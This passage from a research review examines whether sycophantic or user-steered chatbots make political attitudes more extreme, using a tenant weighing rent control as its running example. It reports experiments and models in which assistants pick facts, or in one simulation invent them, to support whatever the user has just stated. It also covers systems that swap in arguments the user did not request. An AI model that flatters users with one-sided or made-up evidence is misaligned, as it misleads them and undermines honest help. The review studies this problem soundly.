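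The models also differed. GPT-4 is older than the other four and may have offered fewer or less specific facts, which would matter if one-sided facts are what strengthens a view. But it was persuasive enough to lower confidence, so general weakness cannot be the full explanation. Perhaps participants were familiar with its supporting arguments but not its opposing ones. Researchers could check this by counting the arguments in each transcript and asking participants which ones they already knew.

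Talking about any issue for several minutes might make people notice how complicated it is, which would lower their confidence and hide a small gain from supporting arguments. Both experiments used an unrelated conversation for comparison, so this should have affected both. However, Sevi and Mekik's conference abstract describes the third version of GPT-4 as engaging neutrally with people's views rather than avoiding politics. If that description is more accurate, their comparison group also discussed politics, and the two designs differ more than they seem to.

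A ceiling effect explains less of Kim and colleagues' results. Their participants rated how much they agreed with a summary of their own position, which they had just checked and corrected, so most must have started near the top of the scale. That would hide any strengthening by an agreeing chatbot, but it would leave plenty of room for a disagreeing chatbot to weaken their views, and this did not happen either. People may be reluctant to disown a statement in their own words. Velez and Liu's early experiments also used positions that participants had described themselves, and they found little change.

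Chatbots that agree with users therefore seem able to make users' attitudes more extreme when they supply facts and those attitudes aren't already extreme, but they don't do so reliably. Because the tenant starts at +1, her attitude could still become more extreme. Much of the evidence that agreement has no effect comes from participants with strong views, so it applies less well to her.

### Assistants without instructions to take a side

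The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run the largest comparison between chatbots and ordinary web searching. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues had 1,147 people in Britain research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and half a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount, and chatbot users finished slightly faster.

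The trial also had a measure called extremism, on which chatbots and search engines again did equally well. It counted how often people crossed the middle of the scale, for example from mostly agreeing with a progressive statement to mostly disagreeing. That is nearly the opposite of the predicted effect, which is that people's existing views become more extreme. The measure would miss the tenant if she moved from +1 to +4 but count her if she moved from +1 to -1, which is no more extreme. Luettgau and colleagues also put the middle of their seven-point scale at 3.5. If the points run from 1 to 7, the middle is 4, and someone who moved from neutral to mild disagreement would count as switching sides.

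The results for private political beliefs are more useful. Researching with either tool made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, again to about the same extent. This shift may have made some progressives more extreme and some conservatives more moderate, but the reported averages don't separate the two groups.

In a follow-up with GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots instructed to support whatever the user already believed had no more effect than a chatbot without the instruction. This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues, but Luettgau's participants were looking up factual claims rather than discussing their views on gun control, and a factual question gives a chatbot less opportunity to take sides. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey likewise found little difference between ChatGPT and Google in how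 much people learned about crime rates and vaccine safety, or in how confident they were about it.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment comes closer to the tenant's situation, because the assistant was told which way each person leaned and a comparison group had no conversation. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much to share with a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. People first said which way they leaned. For some decisions, they then talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes, starting with a prewritten message that described the problem and stated their leaning.

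In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an average of 62% of the considerations the assistant raised supported the person's leaning. Yet the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. The gap between their average choices was 1.03 standard deviations without a conversation, and the assistant reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

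People also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, even though their leaning weakened. A user who feels surer after using an assistant has therefore not necessarily become more extreme.

A more sycophantic version, with 77% supporting considerations, neither narrowed nor widened the gap. Participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots, but the two results need not conflict. Rathje and colleagues compared agreement with disagreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared moderate and high levels of agreement.

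These results count against the assumption that people add arguments up. Suppose someone knows three arguments for her side and one against, and the assistant gives her five more in favour and three against, a mix close to the ordinary assistant's. Count each argument in favour as +1 and each argument against as −1. If all the arguments are new to her and she accepts them, adding moves her from +2 to +4. Averaging moves her from 0.5 to 0.33, so she becomes more moderate, because the answer was less one-sided than what she already knew. An answer with seven in favour and two against, close to the sycophantic version's mix, would leave her average almost unchanged, at 0.54. The starting numbers are invented, but averaging reproduces both of Conlon and Schwardmann's results, while simple adding reproduces neither.

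The idea that people add up the arguments they read could still be right if they already knew most of the supporting ones, since only the opposing ones would then affect their views. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this and found no evidence that opposing arguments had more influence than supporting ones. They favor the explanation that people expect an assistant to agree with them and make allowances for that. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leaning more than others did.

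The decisions were mostly unfamiliar, and people had formed their leanings only moments earlier. Such leanings are easier to give up than an opinion about rent control formed over years of renting. People also told the assistant their leaning without asking it to argue for that side, so it was free to raise objections. The share of supporting considerations in the ordinary version's answers was, if anything, high for such messages. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, about three quarters gave less one-sided answers.

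A request for "arguments for rent control" could easily produce an answer with no opposing arguments, which is more one-sided than either version tested. Across the tasks, each additional percentage point of supporting considerations was associated with a shift of about 0.011 standard deviations toward a wider gap between people who lean in opposite directions. If that relationship continued beyond 77%, the highest share tested, a wholly one-sided answer would push these people about 0.2 standard deviations further apart.

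## Whether balance survives when the user steers

Balance is an obvious remedy for one-sided answers, but it can mean several things. An assistant can be balanced in one sense and still leave the user with a lopsided set of reasons.

### Where balance can be lost

The assistant's stock of arguments is balanced if it includes as many good ones against rent control as for it. An answer is balanced if it gives both sides equal weight. The new arguments the tenant accepts are balanced if as many come from one side as from the other.

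An assistant that has equally many arguments for each side can still give a one-sided answer. Suppose it could give twenty arguments on each side of rent control, but a tenant asks for "arguments for rent control" and gets six in favour and none against. Deffuant and colleagues assumed a balanced stock of arguments throughout, and steering still skewed the arguments their simulated readers saw.

Users can also respond unevenly to a balanced answer. The tenant might accept more of the supporting arguments than the opposing ones, or read one side more carefully. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a chatbot that offered four mainstream headlines about climate change and four alternative ones, some of them calling it a hoax. In the first of two studies, with 177 people, those who believed in many conspiracy theories opened about as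 many articles of each type as everyone else, but they spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones.

A user's attitude can change even if she accepts equally many new arguments for and against. This happens, for example, if her attitude is the average of the arguments she accepts, with each argument for counted as +1 and each against as −1. If she starts with three for and one against, accepting two more on each side lowers her attitude from 0.5 to 0.25.

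### What each new argument does

Deffuant and colleagues' online setting, in which every argument is new, makes it possible to calculate how much a balanced answer helps. Let p be the share of the arguments she sees that favour her side, and q her chance of accepting one of those. Her chance of accepting an opposing argument is then 1 - q. Each new argument moves her one step outwards with probability pq and one step back with probability (1 - p)(1 - q), so on average it moves her by

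pq - (1 - p)(1 - q) = p + q - 1.

This formula doesn't appear in the 2023 paper, but it follows from the paper's rules for choosing and accepting arguments. If the tenant's balance is b = 2 and her bias is β = 0.5, roughly the German participants' level, then q is 0.73. The table compares her with an unbiased reader with the same balance.

| Answer | Share on her side (p) | Average shift, β = 0.5 | Average shift, no bias |
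|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.50 | +0.23 | 0 |
| Steered, γ = 0.4 | 0.69 | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Wholly one-sided | 1.00 | +0.73 | +0.50 |

The last column shows that steering alone strengthens her view, even if she judges every argument fairly. In the column before it, a balanced answer removes a little under half of the drift that the steered answer produces and about two thirds of the drift that the one-sided answer produces. The remaining drift comes from how she judges what she reads, which the assistant doesn't control.

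The drift is zero only when p = 1 - q. At b = 2, 27% of the arguments would have to be on her side, or nearly three objections for every supporting point. At b = 4, about one in eight would. Her neighbour at -2 would need the opposite mix from hers at 2, so no single answer could keep both of their views from drifting.

Like the model behind it, the formula ignores forgetting, gives every argument the same weight, and assumes that she has heard none of the arguments before. The last assumption matters a good deal. If she already knows half of the supporting arguments and none of the opposing ones, the drift from a balanced answer falls from +0.23 to about +0.05. A wholly one-sided answer would still move her by +0.37 per argument.

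Some evidence suggests the formula overstates how much people change their views. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), an experiment on learning about debated topics, chatbot users reported 2.77 new arguments on average, and 66.3% of the users did not change their attitude. In the model, only about 27% of readers like the tenant would end up with their original view after three new arguments in a balanced answer. The gap is large, though the experiment may have missed some small changes because a survey scale is coarser than a count of arguments.

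Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary assistant weakened people's leanings is harder to reconcile with the formula. With 62% of considerations on the user's side, the formula predicts movement toward the middle only if q is below 0.38, and they found no sign that opposing arguments had more influence. The formula is therefore better for comparing kinds of answer than for predicting how far anyone's views will move.

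### Whether users can allow for their own steering

A user who remembers that she asked for only one side could give the arguments she gets less weight. Two papers from 2026 examine this using an ideal Bayesian user, who weighs each piece of evidence by comparing how likely she would be to see it if a claim were true and if it were false. Both papers are about confidence in a claim rather than attitudes, but they show how much careful reasoning can correct for one-sided arguments.

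In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who is unsure whether a claim such as "vaccines are safe" is true. In each round she states an opinion, and she is more likely to state one the more strongly she believes it. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may make it up.

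Chandra and colleagues varied π, the share of sycophantic replies, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. When the user assumed that the chatbot was impartial, this happened in almost no conversations at π = 0 and in half of them at π = 1.

A chatbot that could report only true facts misled her less often, but the rate still rose with π, and the increase was significant even at π = 0.1. This version is closest to the tenant's case, because everything the user reads is true and what she said affects only which facts the chatbot selects.

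Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. She was misled far less often. When the chatbot could invent facts, heavy sycophancy misled her less than mild sycophancy, because she noticed it quickly and stopped trusting the replies. Sycophancy was harder for her to detect when the chatbot was truthful, and at every value of π from 0.2 upwards, this chatbot misled her more often than an impartial one would. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective facts leave weaker statistical evidence of sycophancy than invented ones.

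The tenant has an advantage over this user, because she doesn't have to infer the tilt if she remembers what she asked. With the same settings, a randomly chosen fact on her side should multiply her odds of being right by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). But suppose she knows that the chatbot reports a fact on her side whenever at least one of its two facts supports her. That happens 84% of the time if she is right and 64% if she is wrong, so the fact should multiply her odds by only 1.31. If the chatbot could choose from ten facts, it would nearly always find one for her, whichever side was right, and the multiplier would fall to about 1.006.

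The larger the stock the assistant can draw on, the less a requested argument should move someone who knows how the assistant picked it. This calculation treats all facts as equally strong, and an unusually good argument for rent control should still count even though she asked for it. But she should learn almost nothing from the fact that an assistant can produce six arguments for her side.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a user who doesn't know about the tilt. She states a hypothesis, the assistant gives her examples of what she would see if it were true, and she treats them as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average probability that many such users assign to each hypothesis does not change. Each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis she stated, but the group gets no closer to the truth.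 This requires no biased processing, as in the last column of the table above.

They tested the idea with 557 people and a number puzzle adapted from a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess its rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might get 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule.

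| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | -56.8 |

The ordinary assistant had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People got one-sided evidence from it just by stating a guess, without asking for it. The random sequences, which came closest to an unsteered sample, made people much less sure of their guesses. But number puzzles don't involve people's loyalties, and Batista and Griffiths don't know whether political beliefs would respond the same way.

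Real users probably do some discounting. Frequent AI users seemed to in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and Leung and Urminsky's participants did when asked to imagine the opposite search. But people seldom do this unprompted.

### Systems that add the other side

If users don't correct for the slant of their own questions, the assistant could offer arguments they didn't request. Researchers at Ulm University and their colleagues have worked on this since before chatbots became common. They call it a "self-imposed filter bubble" when a person's own choices, rather than a ranking algorithm, keep opposing arguments away.

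*Towards Modelling Self-imposed Filter Bubbles in Argumentative Dialogue Systems* (Aicher, Minker and Ultes, 2022) analyses how 202 people used BEA, a system that holds 72 linked statements about whether marriage is an outdated institution. Users ask it for points for or against. The participants said they were about equally interested in both sides, but their requests favoured the claim that marriage is outdated. Among those who used menus, 28% of all actions were requests for supporting arguments and 15% were requests for opposing ones.

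The counts cover arguments for or against the claim, not for or against the user's own view, so they are not quite evidence of steering. These people leaned slightly against the claim on average at the start, so many of them may have been asking for arguments against their own view. Their average opinion moved from 2.65 to 2.94 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral.

The next version, described in *Self-imposed Filter Bubble Model for Argumentative Dialogues* (Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2023), estimates how likely a user is to be in a bubble. The estimate depends on how evenly she has explored the two sides, how relevant she finds each subtopic, how much she has learned, and how often the system's facts contradict her beliefs. Hearing opposing arguments improves her score more than hearing further arguments for her own side.

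The system in *Towards Breaking the Self-imposed Filter Bubble in Argumentative Dialogues* (Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2023) acts on that estimate. It grants a user's first five requests. After that, if her score is low, it may replace the argument she asked for with a related one that would broaden her exploration, and explain why. Thirty people used this version, and 30 used one that gave them the arguments they asked for or suggested others that suited their interests. Everyone had to hear at least 20 arguments.

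In the group that got what they asked for, only 15% of requests went against the user's own opinion. After about the eleventh argument, people in the other group began to ask for both sides about equally or stopped naming a side. Those who still named one asked for the opposing side 43% of the time. An assistant's unrequested arguments can therefore change what people ask for as well as what they read. The agreeing chatbot in Sharma, Liao and Xiao's experiment had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

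Eleven of the 30 people given substituted arguments changed sides, compared with two of the 30 who got the arguments they asked for. People can change sides without becoming more moderate, but the published means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how extreme their views were. The typical distance from neutral (the root mean square) rose from about 0.9 to 1.1 points among those who got what they asked for, and stayed at about 0.9 among those given substituted arguments. This fits the prediction, but with 30 people in each group the difference could easily be chance.

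A system that adds opposing arguments has to decide which ones to add. Two people may be equally opposed to rent control, one because it discourages building and the other because it seems unfair to small landlords. A single scale from support to opposition gives them the same position. In *How Different, or Different How?*, Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026) compared such a scale with a method that records a separate position on each of five aspects of an issue. Their dialogue system showed each of 63 people five views on whether to allow animal hunting, and varied only the method for selecting those views.

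With the single scale, more than half of the views shown matched the participant's own overall position. Sessions with the detailed method included an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible positions on the five aspects, compared with 11.0 with the single scale. But the detailed method did not clearly improve understanding. When asked afterwards to reconstruct one of the views, participants got 49% of its positions right with the detailed method and 44% with the single scale, a difference well within chance in so small a study.

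Tarvirdians and colleagues found that people reconstructed positions they opposed about as accurately as those they shared (51% and 56%). People had more trouble with aspects on which they or the speaker had no position. Disagreement apparently didn't stop people from understanding an argument, so if they reject arguments they didn't request, misreading may not be the main reason. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's attitude changed.

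### Estimating instead of deciding

A user can also end up with a lopsided sample of evidence because of when she stops reading. Someone who wants to decide between two options has a reason to stop as soon as the evidence clearly favours one, so she may stop after a striking early argument but keep reading if the evidence is weak or mixed. Kvam, Alaukik and colleagues (2022), in *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism*, show mathematically that even an unbiased, efficient decision-maker will stop with a sample that is more extreme than a representative one.

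They then had 169 people advise an imaginary alien civilization on questions such as which material to use in a power station. Each click on a button gave a new piece of information comparing two options, and on average the information favoured neither. Half the participants had to choose an option, and the rest had to estimate how much better one option was than the other.

The information the choosers collected varied 1.18 times as much as a representative sample would. For the estimators the figure was 1.01, so their information was almost exactly as extreme as a representative sample. Estimators also clicked about a third of a click more per question. In both groups, people who happened to see extreme information tended to stop clicking sooner.

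Kvam and colleagues measured how extreme the information people saw was, not how extreme their attitudes were. The issues were invented, so nobody had a prior view to amplify, and people couldn't steer with the button. Still, the remedy would be easy to try with an assistant. The tenant could ask how much rent control would change rents and construction over ten years, instead of whether it is right, and an assistant could frame its answer that way without being asked. This might keep her reading longer and make her question less one-sided, but it wouldn't make her judge the answer more fairly.

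### Objections to adding opposing arguments

Some people have good reasons to want only one side. The tenant may be preparing to speak at a council meeting where landlords will make the opposing case. Developers' rules generally allow such requests, and a system that replaced the arguments she requested with others would not be doing what she asked. Aicher and colleagues warned against forcing new information on users. Adding an objection after the requested points is less intrusive but has a smaller effect. By the formula above, one objection after six supporting arguments would lower the average shift per argument only from 0.73 to 0.59.

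If an assistant gave a supporter of rent control three objections for every supporting point, to keep her view where it was, it would be managing her opinion. There is no reason to think her current level of support is the right one, and if the case for rent control is good, she ought to favour it more strongly after reading it. But when users steer, a neighbour who opposes rent control just as strongly can draw on the same stock of arguments and become equally sure of the opposite. Where each of them ends up then depends more on where they started than on the merits of rent control.

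Giving both sides equal space can also mislead users when the evidence strongly favours one side. Shreya Dubey, who led the study of the climate chatbot, told Dolan that presenting mainstream and alternative views side by side made the tool widely acceptable but risked "creating a false equivalence". Dividing the space according to the evidence avoids this, but it can still make people who already agree with the better-supported side more extreme. With β = 0.5 and three arguments against rent control for every one in favour, the neighbour at -2 would move outwards by 0.48 per argument, while the tenant at +2 would hardly move.

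Users might also leave for a more agreeable assistant. In Song and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the opposing chatbot less than the others and thought it communicated worse. Wise and colleagues suggest that people with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them, so those with the most one-sided arguments might be the first to leave.

But people seem to mind being offered both sides much less than being argued against. Leung and Urminsky's participants found broad answers as useful as narrow ones. In Dubey's studies, people who distrusted mainstream views trusted the balanced chatbot more than other participants did. In Aicher and colleagues' experiment, interest in the topic rose from 3.47 to 3.97 out of 5 among people who heard substituted arguments, and fell from 3.67 to 3.20 among those who got what they asked for. The first group rejected many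 more arguments, 65 compared with 3, but asked to go back to the previous argument only eight times. However, they had agreed to hear at least 20 arguments for $10, whereas the tenant can close the window after one.
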